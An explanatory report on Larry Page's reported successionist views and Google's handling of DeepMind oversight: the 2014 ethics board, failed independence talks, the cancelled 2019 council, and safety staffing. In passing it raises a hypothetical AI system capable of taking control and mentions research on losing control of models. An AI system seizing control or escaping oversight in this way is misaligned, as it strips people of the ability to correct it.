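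Someone who holds a merger view has more reason to be careful, because an AI that ignores its makers' wishes is unlikely to help them upload themselves. The view that humans deserve no special weight predicts little about how a company will act until AIs have interests. Even then, a company could hold that view and still oversee its AIs strictly, just as people inspect the work of surgeons and pilots without thinking less of them.

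According to Tegmark, one of Page's main worries was that paranoia about AI would delay the digital future. Someone with that worry would hesitate to give a veto to outsiders chosen for their concern about AI, and would prefer to release models quickly. An AI Frontiers essay describes a more extreme hypothetical case, in which the public votes to limit the power of AIs, but developers who disagree still release a system capable of taking control. The essay gives no example of a company doing anything like this.

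The cosmic part of Page's argument is a reason for patience. If a digital civilisation would flourish for a billion years, a ten-year delay would shorten that by one hundred-millionth, so the delay would be worthwhile if it improved the chances of a good outcome by even slightly more than that. A successionist who is in a hurry must think that safety work barely helps, fear that a delay would become permanent, or want to see the results in their own lifetime.

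Page's other main worry, in Tegmark's account, was that paranoia would lead to a military takeover of AI. This gives him a reason to oppose military control of AI, and it is the only reported part of his view that clearly conflicts with an obvious source of revenue. The worry applies less clearly to selling an army access to a finished model, because the company would still control the model's development. He might even support such a sale if he thought the government would otherwise seize the technology.

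### Why money predicts much the same

A company that wants profit will also release models quickly when a rival is winning its customers, and it won't want outsiders to have the power to block products that cost billions to develop. It will pay for some safety work, because customers dislike unreliable products and regulators can fine it, but probably not for work that protects the whole world at its own expense. An ordinary ambitious executive at Google would therefore do most of what a hurried successionist would do.

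Working on AI may even lead people to these views. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that AI progress and its risks are painful to think about, so people will be drawn to ideologies that make replacement by AI seem desirable, heroic or inevitable. If this is right, successionism and haste would tend to appear together in AI companies even if the beliefs had no effect on anyone's decisions.

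### How much an act can prove

Bayes' rule gives a simple way to decide how much a company's act counts for one explanation over another:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the act if the view mattered ÷ probability of the act if only money mattered)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose someone thinks at first that there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a founder's successionism influenced an AI company's decisions. The alternative is that money and competition fully explain them.

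The company then rushes out a chatbot because a rival's has become popular. This had an 80% chance of happening whether the founder's view mattered or only money did, so the odds stay at 1 to 4. Ten more releases like this wouldn't change the odds either, although a list of eleven might look damning.

Next, the company turns down a profitable contract that would have put an army in charge of its AI research. Suppose the chance of this was 30% if the founder's view mattered and 15% if only money did. The refusal was twice as likely under the first explanation, so the odds of that explanation double to 2 to 4, a chance of about 33%.

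The sum can mislead if it leaves out an explanation. For example, the company may have refused the contract because its engineers threatened to resign, a reason unrelated to digital successors or to profit from the contract. The sum can also mislead if it counts one decision twice, for example by treating a refusal and the press release announcing it as separate evidence.

### What to look for in each episode

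Connecting a decision at Google to Page or Brin requires some sign that one of them made it, pushed for it or blocked it, because even a decision that looks successionist could have come from someone else. People from Google DeepMind attended Faggella's symposium, for instance, though they may not have agreed with him, since even one of the speakers, the former congressman Brad Carson, argued that AI should remain a tool. Andrew Critch, a Berkeley researcher whom AI Frontiers cites, estimates that one in ten people who work in AI would accept the end of humanity because they think AI will be morally better, and one in twenty because they think it will be better at surviving. If his guesses are even roughly right, Google employs many such people besides any founder who shares their view.

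The reasons people gave at the time also matter, especially those given in private emails and meetings. Memories change, as Musk's story about Page shows, and public statements leave out embarrassing motives. A founder is unlikely to announce that he opposes a safety measure because it would hold back humanity's successors, but he might say so to a colleague.

The most informative decisions are those where the view conflicts with profit. Examples include refusing a lucrative military contract, giving AIs protections that cost money and don't please customers, and delaying a profitable model to find out whether its successors would be conscious.

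## What safety board did DeepMind's founders win in 2014, and what became of it?

Larry Page was Google's chief executive when it bought DeepMind in January 2014, and he had courted the lab himself. The sellers wanted an outside check on how Google would use their technology. Page agreed, though he would have had a reason to refuse if he thought frightened people might hold back digital minds, or if he cared only about profit. As far as outsiders can tell, the resulting board never decided anything and may have met only once.

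### How DeepMind came up for sale

The fullest account of the negotiations is in *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of DeepMind by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby. Hassabis talked to Mallaby for the book. As with Isaacson's biography of Musk, the author had good access to a central character, but that character cares how the story is told. The book also relies on people's memories of events about ten years earlier.

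DeepMind had no products and struggled to raise money. Peter Thiel, a venture capitalist, had invested in 2010, partly because hardly anyone else believed in the lab's goal. By late 2012 he thought the lab had become too expensive and too mainstream, and he didn't want to invest more. Hassabis saw himself as a scientist and resented the time he spent fundraising.

Musk was another early investor in DeepMind. According to Mallaby, he bragged to Page about his stake, which may have unintentionally helped prompt Google's interest. Page then approached Hassabis, who wasn't enthusiastic about joining Google. But Google could supply the computing power he needed to pursue AGI, and DeepMind would have struggled to pay for that alone.

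Of the three founders, Suleyman pushed hardest on governance. He demanded that an independent board, rather than Google, have the final say over any deployment of DeepMind's technology. DeepMind was short of money and could not easily insist on this, so he bluffed that it had rich backers.

Facebook was another serious bidder for DeepMind and offered more money than Google, but it had no interest in the governance plans. Hassabis talked to Mark Zuckerberg and came away thinking that Zuckerberg didn't see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk also tried to buy the lab in early 2014, but the founders turned him down.

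The founders gave up money by choosing Google over Facebook, which suggests that they were sincere about safety. But they also wanted Google's computers and preferred a chief executive who took AGI seriously, so it is hard to know how much they gave up for the board.

### Why Google accepted the terms

The founders got three conditions into the sale. Nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, an ethics and safety review board would oversee it, and the lab would stay in London. Press reports at the time gave prices ranging from $400 million to $650 million.

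Don Harrison, who negotiated for Google, objected that this structure reduced the company's control over what it was buying. Buyers normally want to own a company outright, and it was Harrison's job to get that for Google, so his objection can be explained without any theory about digital successors. Much of Google's later resistance to independent oversight could likewise have come from people who had never thought about digital successors.

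Patrick Pichette, then Google's chief financial officer, gives a more flattering account, in which Google's leaders, presumably including Page, were already worried about losing control of AI. If he is right, Page was less carefree in 2014 than Musk makes him sound, and DeepMind's founders were asking him to act on a worry he already had. But a former executive is likely to remember his colleagues as responsible. Page could also have worried about AI in 2014 and still thought it would almost certainly turn out well, as Tegmark heard him say the next year.

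The simplest explanation for Page's agreement is that he wanted DeepMind badly and the conditions seemed to demand little of Google. A rival was offering more money, so Google had to compete on something else. DeepMind's best-known program played Atari games, so Google gave up nothing that year by making a promise about who would control far more powerful systems. It probably didn't expect to give up much later, either. As late as 2022, most people saw even talk of AGI as fringe, according to Time's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. The ban on military use also demanded little, because DeepMind had nothing to sell to an army, and it fit Page's reported fear of a military takeover of AI.

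This makes the deal weak evidence about Page's beliefs. He accepted a limit that someone in a hurry to create digital successors should have disliked, which counts slightly against the idea that such a view guided him. It would be much stronger evidence if Google had given something up when he accepted the limit. Page may not have favoured digital successors yet when he signed.

### Which terms are on paper

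Neither company has published the sale agreement, so the public has to rely on what people have said about it.

The best-supported part of the story is that the board existed. The Information, a technology news site, reported it in January 2014, when the sale became public. According to a summary of that report quoted on the blog Afflictor, DeepMind had insisted on the board before agreeing to a deal, and the board would have the authority to determine how Google could use AI research. Hassabis and Suleyman later talked about the board openly, so it was not invented afterwards to make the founders look good.

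The strongest claim about the board's powers came five years later from *1843*, a magazine published by *The Economist*. According to 9to5Google's summary, a person familiar with the transaction told *1843* that both sides had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale, and that it would stop Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own. The contract gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created, "whenever it may be created". The document very probably exists, but outsiders know of its contents through an anonymous source.

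The wording of the military ban comes from Hassabis. Alex Turner, in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, quotes him as saying that under the agreement no DeepMind technology would serve "military or intelligence purposes". Turner was a research scientist at Google DeepMind until June 2026. Time describes the same promise as covering "military or weapons purposes". The difference matters, because a spy agency could use an AI system to sift intercepted messages without going near a weapon. Only the contract could settle which version is right. (Google has since dropped the ban in either form.)

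The London condition, Suleyman's bluff, Harrison's objection and Pichette's account of the leaders' worries also come from people's memories. There is little reason to doubt the London condition, since the lab did stay in London.

### What was the board supposed to do?

Hassabis described the board much more mildly in a 2014 interview, some months after the sale. He was still setting it up inside Google "to consider the possible downsides" of advanced AI, in the interviewer's words, which 9to5Google reprinted. Hassabis said with a laugh that his researchers were still playing Atari games, but added that they were "on the first rungs of the ladder".

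So there are at least four versions of the board's job, and the board would have had much more to do in its early years under some than under others.

| Version | The board's job | Work for it in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Suleyman's demand | Have the last word on deployment | Some, whenever Google wanted to use DeepMind's technology |
| The Information, January 2014 | Determine how Google may use AI research | A lot, especially if this included research from outside DeepMind |
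| *1843*, 2019 | Control any AGI that DeepMind creates | None until AGI exists |
| Hassabis, 2014 | Consider possible downsides | Discussion only |

If the *1843* version is accurate, the founders had won a board with great power that would begin only when a system counted as AGI. The board would have had no reason to interfere with ordinary products, which may be why Google accepted it. But someone would have had to decide what counted as AGI. If Google decided, it could have delayed the board's power indefinitely by saying that its latest system wasn't quite general enough. If the board decided, its members would have needed regular access to DeepMind's unpublished work and enough expertise to judge it.

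It is also unclear whom the board was independent of. Suleyman had asked for an independent body, Hassabis was setting one up inside Google, and Futurism, also summarising *1843*, took the safeguards to mean that AGI might remain with Hassabis and his team. A board that kept AGI with his team would protect DeepMind from Google without protecting anyone else from the risks of DeepMind's own conduct.

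### Secrecy

Google refused to say who was on the board. In June 2015 a journalist asked Suleyman why, and he agreed with the complaint. "That's what I said to Larry," he replied, as quoted in eTeknix's *Google Scoffs at Artificial Intelligence Scarmongering*. He added that "fundamentally we remain a corporation".

This rare public remark connects Page personally with the running of the board. It implies that Suleyman thought Page could lift the secrecy and had raised the matter with him. Suleyman didn't report Page's answer, but the names stayed secret, so either Page said no or nobody acted. Suleyman's comment about being a corporation suggests an ordinary commercial reason for the secrecy, since companies rarely volunteer information about who can restrict their products.

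A more embarrassing reason may have been that Google had hardly anyone to name. The board's membership may not have been settled in June 2015, when Suleyman made his remark. The earliest meeting anyone has described took place two months later, about nineteen months after the sale.

### The meeting at SpaceX

The board met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Mallaby writes that Musk and Page attended, along with Reid Hoffman, a prominent investor and co-founder of LinkedIn. The DeepMind side presented its plans, but the group did not agree on anything.

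Musk was a strange choice of host. He had tried to buy DeepMind the year before and was still bitter about losing it to Google. He had taken to calling Hassabis an evil genius because Hassabis had once worked on a computer game called *Evil Genius*. He had also quarreled with Page in Napa only a few weeks earlier.

Hassabis's hopes for how AGI would be built may explain the invitation. He thought the safest way was to gather the best researchers in a single team, something like the Manhattan Project, because a race between several labs would tempt each of them to cut corners. On this view, it made sense to give powerful and worried people like Musk a role in overseeing DeepMind so that they wouldn't feel they had to start their own lab.

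In December 2015 Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI, with Hoffman among its financial backers. Hassabis was furious. According to Mallaby, DeepMind had invited Musk and Hoffman in good faith, and they used what they heard about its plans to double-cross Hassabis.

Musk's position looks worse because he was already planning a competitor when he hosted DeepMind's safety board in August 2015. Emails that came out during his lawsuit against OpenAI show that Altman suggested to him that May that it would be good if someone other than Google developed AGI first. In June Altman sent him a plan for a new lab, and Musk agreed to it.

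The emails also weaken Musk's claim in court that OpenAI exists because Page called him a speciesist. Musk agreed to Altman's plan before the Napa party, so the quarrel there may have made him more determined but can't have given him the idea. The board's failure can't have done so either, because the board hadn't met yet.

### After SpaceX

Reports from the following years disagree about whether the board still existed. pbokelly's *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (2016) quotes an interview from that year in which Hassabis spoke of an internal ethics board of philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople. He said DeepMind would probably disclose their names "shortly". He also wanted to set up an external board shared by several computing companies, but didn't think his engineers needed ethical advice on their experiments yet.

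Nature World News (2016) was still asking that December who sat on the board, and noted that Suleyman had said in 2015 that he wanted to publish the list. By then DeepMind had joined a partnership with Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and Google to share good practice in AI. The partnership was closer to Hassabis's external board, but sharing good practice is much weaker than being able to stop Google from using a system.

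In October 2017 DeepMind opened a research unit on the ethics of AI. Legassick and Harding (2017), in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, wrote that technologists must take responsibility for the effects of their work. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017), citing the *Guardian*, reported that this unit was not the board from the sale. DeepMind named the unit's outside advisers, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Diane Coyle, but not the members of the original board, who supposedly had power over its technology. Gizmodo observed that it was still unclear what that board had done in three and a half years.

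Silicon Republic also reports that the board first convened in early 2016, which conflicts with Mallaby's account of a meeting in August 2015. One of the dates could be wrong. It is also possible that the SpaceX group fell apart and DeepMind or Google put together a different board a few months later, though that board would have left even less of a record than the first. A second board would fit Hassabis's description of philosophers and lawyers, which doesn't sound much like Musk, Page and Hoffman.

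The last possible reference to the board is from March 2023, when Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023) mentioned in passing that DeepMind had an internal ethics review board. This could have been a successor to the 2014 board or an unrelated committee that reviewed research projects.

Neither Google nor DeepMind has published the board's minutes, member list or decisions. Outsiders therefore don't know how often it met after August 2015, whether anyone formally dissolved it, or whether the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement is still in force. The agreement's status matters in practice now that Hassabis thinks AGI is close, because the agreement reportedly covers AGI whenever it arrives.

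### Who was to blame?

Page had possible motives for resisting a board devoted to AI's dangers. He ran the company it was supposed to restrain, and he reportedly worried that fear of AI would delay the digital future. But the failure to agree involved more than one person, and Page's presence in the room is not evidence that he blocked anything.

Page is easier to fault for what happened next. If Musk's defection had been the only problem, Google could have replaced him, published the new membership and scheduled another meeting. Page had the authority to order all of this, but apparently either he didn't or his orders had little effect.

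Page's opinion of digital successors would explain this neglect, but so would several more ordinary reasons. Google announced its reorganisation into Alphabet in the same month as the SpaceX meeting, so Page was busy with other work. Harrison's objection also still applied, because a working board would have reduced Google's control. And after OpenAI's launch, any executive would have hesitated to show DeepMind's plans to another group of well-connected outsiders.

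Musk's conflict of interest did more direct damage. He was hearing confidential plans from a lab he intended to compete with, which most company boards would treat as grounds for excluding him. He may have sincerely believed that an AGI under Page's control would be a disaster and that a rival was the best protection against it, but even that better motive wouldn't have made him a suitable overseer. His departure also ended any hope of keeping AGI research in a single careful team, which was the strategy behind the board.

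Still, a well-designed board can survive losing a member, even a treacherous one. DeepMind's board seems to have had no public rules about who could join, how it made decisions, or what happened if members couldn't agree. The known participants were rich and famous people with their own businesses to run, and one of them was the chief executive of the company being overseen.

They also disagreed about what the board was for. Musk feared that machines would wipe out humanity, while Page thought this fear was dangerous. Suleyman, who had fought hardest for the board, said in June 2015 that talk of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) had become "a real distraction" from the core issues of ethics and safety. Even without Musk's conflict of interest, the three would have had trouble agreeing on an agenda. Because DeepMind was so far from AGI, they faced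 no urgent decision that required them to settle their differences.

Secrecy made all this worse. Hardly anybody knew who was on the 2014 board, so it was very easy to dissolve quietly. If the public had known the members' names, journalists could have asked them whether they were still meeting, and a member could have resigned in protest. Turner argues from his experience at Google DeepMind that AI companies need review bodies that nobody can quietly dissolve.

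The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement would also have been difficult to enforce. According to 9to5Google's summary, it was between Google and DeepMind, which Google owned after the sale. A parent company can normally choose its subsidiary's directors, and directors chosen by Google would have been unlikely to sue it. The agreement could have let the founders or the board members enforce it themselves, but there is no public sign that it did. Without that right, the founders' main leverage was the threat to resign.

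The board therefore failed mostly because of its design, and it failed so quickly because of Musk's conduct. Page's views may help explain why nobody at Google rescued it, though there is no direct evidence that they did. A chief executive with conventional opinions about humanity could easily have let the same board lapse.

Hassabis eventually lost faith in arrangements like this. He told his biographer, in a passage that Turner quotes, that he had at first wanted to ensure safety "in a way that would be trustless", meaning without depending on anyone's good intentions. He later decided to build trust with Google's leaders instead, so that he would be included when safety questions came up. Before that, he and his co-founders spent years asking Google for more independence, in talks they called Project Mario.

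## Why did DeepMind fail to gain independence from Google?

From 2015 to 2021, DeepMind's founders tried to gain more independence from Google, but they got almost nothing they asked for. Mallaby, whose book has the fullest account of Project Mario, says that Page supported their plan throughout and that Pichai turned it down. Page was Pichai's boss until the end of 2019 and could have overruled him, but he let Pichai decide.

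### A board that Google couldn't control

Google's reorganisation in August 2015 gave DeepMind's founders a chance to seek independence. Page announced that a new parent company, Alphabet, would hold the businesses that were "pretty far afield" of Google's main internet products, leaving Google "a bit slimmed down" (reprinted in Gruber, 2015). If health and self-driving car projects could leave Google, perhaps DeepMind could too.

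But the founders wanted more than the same status as those projects. They proposed a 3-3-3 board, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three who were independent.

If such a board had decided by simple majority, five of the nine votes would have been enough to win. Neither Alphabet's three members nor DeepMind's three could have passed or blocked anything alone. If the two sides disagreed and each voted as a bloc, the side that persuaded two of the three independents would have won. A lot would therefore have depended on who picked the independents. If Alphabet did, it could have had six friendly votes out of nine, and the plan would have changed very little.

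Alphabet's ownership could also have undone the plan. Under British company law, a shareholder with more than half of the votes can normally dismiss a company's directors, and one with three quarters can rewrite its rules. A 3-3-3 board at a company that Alphabet still owned outright would have lasted only as long as Alphabet allowed it.

The founders therefore wanted to turn DeepMind into what they called a "global interest company". According to Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, the options they proposed over the years included a partial spin-out and a legal structure that non-profit groups use. They reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build.

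A non-profit can hire people, sell things and make a surplus, but it can't pay that surplus to owners. If DeepMind had become one, Google would have had to give up both its control of DeepMind and its claim on DeepMind's future profits.

The independence plan offered much better protection against misuse by Google than against a mistake by DeepMind. DeepMind's leaders had drafted rules against the use of their AI in autonomous weapons or surveillance, and an independent DeepMind could have enforced those rules against Google. But DeepMind itself wanted to build AGI, and the 3-3-3 board would have held it back only if at least two independent members had sided with Alphabet.

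### How a yes became a no

Hassabis held five rounds of talks with Page. By 2016 there was a term sheet, a usually non-binding outline of a deal that precedes the contract. That November, Pichai and David Drummond, Alphabet's chief legal officer, reversed Google's position.

According to Mallaby, Pichai's reason was that AI was central to Google's products. This fits his public statements in 2016, when he told customers and investors that Google was becoming an "AI first" company. He could hardly have let its most famous AI lab go in the same year. DeepMind had also become much more famous since the talks began, because its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, in March 2016. The win strengthened Hassabis's bargaining position, but it also made Google more reluctant to lose him.

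DeepMind's research helped cut energy costs in Google's data centres and later improved battery life on Android phones, although The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021) calls the financial benefits unclear. Pichai was presumably thinking less about these benefits than about what DeepMind might invent next.

To leave Google, DeepMind needed outside funding. The founders planned to raise $5 billion, and Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion of it. Hoffman was a surprising ally because he had attended the safety board's meeting at SpaceX and then helped fund OpenAI.

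These sums look large next to DeepMind's 2019 loss of £477 million, or about $660 million. At that rate, Hoffman's pledge would have lasted about eighteen months and the full $5 billion about seven and a half years. But AI research was about to become far more expensive. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) reports that OpenAI projected losses of $14 billion for 2026. At that rate, $5 billion would last about four months.

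An independent DeepMind would therefore have needed a large income or repeated rounds of fundraising, and Hassabis had shown little interest in either. DeepMind had a project to apply AI to financial trading, and it held exploratory talks with BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. Staff were surprised when Hassabis didn't make the project a priority, and it eventually disbanded, according to people interviewed for a story carried by bdnews24 (2025). He may have had good reasons, since a trading business could easily have distracted the lab from science, but DeepMind also had a strong reason to find its own revenue if it wanted to stop depending on Google.

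Mallaby writes in his book that lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let DeepMind become independent. When the two sides met to settle the matter, Page and Brin arrived hours late. Page still favoured the spin-out, but he left the decision to Pichai, who refused.

### Why didn't Page overrule Pichai?

Page had the power to give DeepMind independence, since Pichai reported to him, and Page and Brin could outvote any investors who complained about losing it.

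Page may have backed the plan because he thought it would make AI safer. Pichette remembers that Google's leaders were already worried about losing control of AI in 2014, which fits this explanation, as does the effort that five rounds of talks must have taken. The plan would also have let independent people restrain DeepMind, which Page should have disliked if his only fear was that safety concerns would delay AI.

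But Page's later behaviour suggests that he did not think the safety of AGI depended on this board. He left the choice to Pichai, the executive with the strongest commercial reason to refuse, and then arrived hours late for the meeting. He had also done little to save the 2014 safety board, which would have been much easier to keep going. At most, he seems to have thought that independent oversight was a good idea but not worth a fight with Pichai.

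Indifference better explains the lateness and the deference. Page often delegated. In November 2015 an interviewer asked him about Google's plans in China, a commercially and morally important question for the company, and he answered, "I've delegated this question to Sundar." Lashinsky (2015), in *Why Larry Page Created Alphabet*, found this offhand remark the most memorable part of the interview. Page added that he helped Pichai think about the question, so he hadn't lost interest altogether.

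Page's late arrival is weak evidence that he didn't care what happened to DeepMind, though. Brin was late too, and they could have missed the start of the meeting for many reasons. If Page didn't care, he would also have had no reason to sit through five rounds of talks or to keep supporting a plan that his own deputy opposed.

A third explanation is that Page wanted a smaller Google and more independent companies around it. Letting DeepMind out would have been a natural next step after the Alphabet reorganisation, and Page remained enthusiastic about the reorganisation during the talks. In April 2017 he wrote to investors that the new structure had given entrepreneurs "the autonomy and speed they need" (quoted in Fortune, 2017). Hassabis was asking for the same autonomy and speed, and for a board that Alphabet couldn't control.

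However, Page didn't want to move all of Google's ambitious projects out of the company. In the *2015 Founders' Letter*, he wrote that he was letting Pichai write most of the letter because most of Alphabet's big bets were inside Google. Page's test was that a project belonged outside Google if it was far from Google's main products. DeepMind's work on games and neuroscience looked far from web search in 2015, but Pichai was arguing that AI would soon be part of everything Google sold. If Pichai was right, DeepMind belonged inside Google under Page's test.

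This makes the third explanation the most convincing, with some indifference mixed in. Page believed that the people running a business should be free to run it. That would lead him both to sympathise with Hassabis, who wanted to run DeepMind, and to defer to Pichai, who ran Google and said that it needed DeepMind. A concern for safety explains only his support for Hassabis, and indifference explains only his deference to Pichai. But no public document records Page's reasons, so this is an inference from what he said about other matters.

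A more cynical possibility is that Page and Pichai used the negotiations to keep DeepMind's researchers at Google for several years without giving them anything. As long as Hassabis thought that Page was on his side, he had a reason to stay and keep negotiating, even though Pichai would not yield. There is no evidence that Page and Pichai planned this, but Page's encouragement would have had this effect even if he didn't intend it.

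All of this assumes that Page really supported the spin-out. Hassabis is probably the main source for that, and he still worked for Pichai when Mallaby's book came out. It would have been safer for him to blame Page, who had left management, than his current boss, so the account is more believable because it blames Pichai. But Hassabis knew only what Page told him, and Page may have overstated his support to please a valued colleague.

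No one has reported that digital successors came up in these talks. If Page had wanted to stop worried outsiders from delaying the digital future, he would probably have opposed a board on which outsiders held the balance of power, but he supported it. This counts against the theory somewhat more than the 2014 sale does, because by 2016 DeepMind was plainly valuable and Google would have lost something by letting it go. However, Page may have expected a freer DeepMind to reach AGI sooner. It was Pichai who refused, and he is not reported to have any sympathy for digital successors and gave an ordinary commercial reason.

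### Nine days of outside advice

While DeepMind was still negotiating, Google tried a different kind of oversight. On 26 March 2019 it announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of eight outsiders who would discuss hard questions under its AI Principles, the rules for AI work it had published the year before. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, gave facial recognition and fairness in machine learning as examples of such questions in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019). The members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state.

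The council was far weaker than the board DeepMind wanted. It would have met four times in 2019, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions. Its members would have had no power to block a product, no pay, and very little time to find out what Google was doing. Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019) calls a seat on it "toothless" and doubts that four meetings could have produced useful advice.

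Google's staff objected to some of the members. More than 2,300 employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, because of her comments about transgender people and her organisation's scepticism about climate change. Others objected to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, because Google's staff had been arguing over military work. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew. Floridi said publicly that James should go, but he stayed on.

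On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google cancelled the council. It said the group couldn't work as intended "in the current environment" and promised to find other ways to get outside opinions. Later that month, it reportedly also disbanded a British panel that had reviewed DeepMind's work with the public health service since 2016, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*.

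The petition had asked Google only to remove James. Google could have replaced her and kept the council, just as it could have replaced Musk on the 2014 safety board, but both times it dropped the whole body. Closing the council was probably easier, since any replacement for James would have annoyed someone else, and the council had brought Google only bad publicity. Nobody has reported that Page or Brin helped set it up or close it.

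The episode is evidence against the idea that publicity would have saved the 2014 board. Google published the name of every council member, and the council still collapsed much faster than the secret 2014 board. Publicity did force Google to admit what had happened and give a reason, which it has never done for the earlier board. But it couldn't save the council when Google, which had created it, was free to end it with a blog post.

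### The end of the talks

In December 2019 Page and Brin gave up their executive jobs. Their announcement, reprinted in The Loop's *A letter from Larry and Sergey* (2019), made Pichai "responsible and accountable" for Google and for Alphabet's investments in its other companies. The founders said they would keep talking to him regularly. Pichai, who had rejected DeepMind's plan, now ran the parent company as well, and Page, who had supported it, no longer had the authority to approve it. Suleyman, who had pushed hardest for outside control, had also left DeepMind for Google that year.

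The talks went on for about another sixteen months. In late April 2021, Hassabis told staff on a video call that the talks had failed, the *Wall Street Journal* reported the following month. According to the *Journal*'s sources, Google held that a non-profit structure made no sense when it had put so much money into DeepMind.

This differs slightly from the reason Mallaby attributes to Pichai, but the two fit together. Google had spent years paying for research, and it could earn the money back only by using that research in its products. Both reasons are commercial, and an owner with no interest in the fate of humanity or of digital minds would probably have given the same reasons.

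A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that the lab had "explored different structures" within Alphabet and still had operational autonomy. That description understates the talks, which had included a plan to put DeepMind beyond any single company's control.

Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, whose members were mostly senior Google executives, would review DeepMind's work instead of an independent board. The council was an internal body, reportedly the highest that reviewed sensitive projects at Google, and was separate from the similarly named council that Google had cancelled in 2019. Google also planned to enlarge its AI ethics team.

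Members of an internal council can see unpublished work, and because they run the company, colleagues are likely to do what they say. The cancelled council would have had neither that access nor that authority. But DeepMind's founders had worried that Google might misuse their technology, and executives who answer to Google's chief executive are poorly placed to guard against that. Alphabet would have had a third of the seats on the 3-3-3 board, while Google's executives had most of the seats on the internal council, and Google could change the council's membership at any time.

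### Hassabis's case for a seat at the table

Hassabis concluded from these years that he would rather have a say in decisions, earned by winning the trust of Google's leaders, than formal guarantees. Many people who worry about AI would disagree.

There is a decent case for relying on a trusted insider rather than a formal arrangement. A contract or charter has to describe dangers in advance, and nobody writing one in 2014 could have known what a dangerous AI system would look like ten years later. A trusted insider can judge each case as it comes and hears about problems early. Formal arrangements had also gone badly for DeepMind. The safety board it won hardly ever met, and it then spent years trying to get a second board that was never created.

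Independence would also have left Hassabis with no say over Google Brain, which would have kept building AI in California. By staying, he gained control of both groups when Google merged them in April 2023. Google did so because it was afraid of falling behind in the AI race, Alba and Love (2023) reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*. If he cared mainly about how the most powerful systems would turn out, this was arguably a better position than running a smaller lab that was always short of money.

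Google's wealth may have helped with safety too, since a lab under less financial pressure can more easily wait. Hassabis told Axios at Davos that he felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions" about things like advertising. But the race still put pressure on him, and he had ambitions of his own, which matter when a company's safety depends on one person's judgment. Mallaby describes a common criticism that Hassabis is so consumed with being the person who brings AI to the world that it distorts DeepMind's mission.

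Personal trust is also fragile, because it works only while the company needs the person and the person stays in the job. Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day in August 2026. He had been moving away from those duties for a year, according to Semafor's *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, and one executive said people at Google expected the change to speed up its AI work. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) quoted an engineer who called the change a "small step" in a gradual loss of independence. Google disputed that power was moving to California and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

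Hassabis still has some role in Google's leadership. Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* also names him chief scientist of Alphabet, and in it he says he will work closely with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters". He may have more time for safety now that he has no product deadlines to meet. However, he can now only advise Kavukcuoglu, not direct him, and nothing public requires Pichai to listen to either of them. Google's 2026 deal with the Pentagon had already tested how much influence Hassabis's position gave him.

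Outsiders can't easily tell how well the arrangement works. If Hassabis talked Pichai out of a reckless release, or tried and failed, the public would probably never hear about it. A board with published powers and minutes would leave at least some evidence. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner says that he sent Hassabis a proposal, that Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, and that nothing came of it.

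Hassabis doesn't seem to think trust is enough for the industry as a whole. In July 2026, three weeks before he gave up his post, he proposed a US watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate a slowdown if the dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary on the proposal, compares this body to FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. Google couldn't dissolve such a watchdog or choose its members. The rules would also apply to OpenAI and Anthropic, so Google would have less reason to fear that caution would put it behind.

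## How large is Google's safety staff, and do its rules bind releases?

Without an independent board, the safety of Google's AI depends mostly on the company's safety researchers and its rules for releasing models. Google has put real effort into both, but it also decides what resources the researchers get, what the rules mean and whether a model has met them.

### How many people work on it?

Google DeepMind's main group for preventing severe harm from AI is AGI Safety and Alignment. (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.) In August 2024, the group's researchers estimated that it had 30 to 50 people, depending on who is counted. The estimate excludes staff who work on the safety of current products.

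Time reported that nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees, about 5% of the unit, had signed a letter. That suggests the unit had roughly 4,000 employees at the time, so about one in a hundred was working on the dangers of AGI.

The group had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, about 90% in total, so it probably had only 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023. It doesn't seem to have published a later count. If it has kept growing by 38% a year, it now has between 60 and 110 people, though the rest of Google DeepMind has presumably grown too.

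One per cent seems low for a lab founded to build AGI. Still, it is hard to reconcile with complete indifference, because no customer was asking Google in 2024 for protection against machines that escape human control.

### What the safety teams do

*Google Deepmind*, an entry in an online survey of AI safety research, lists several separate teams. One finds ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Another works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Others test models for dangerous abilities, build safeguards against misuse, and study how people might lose control of a model.

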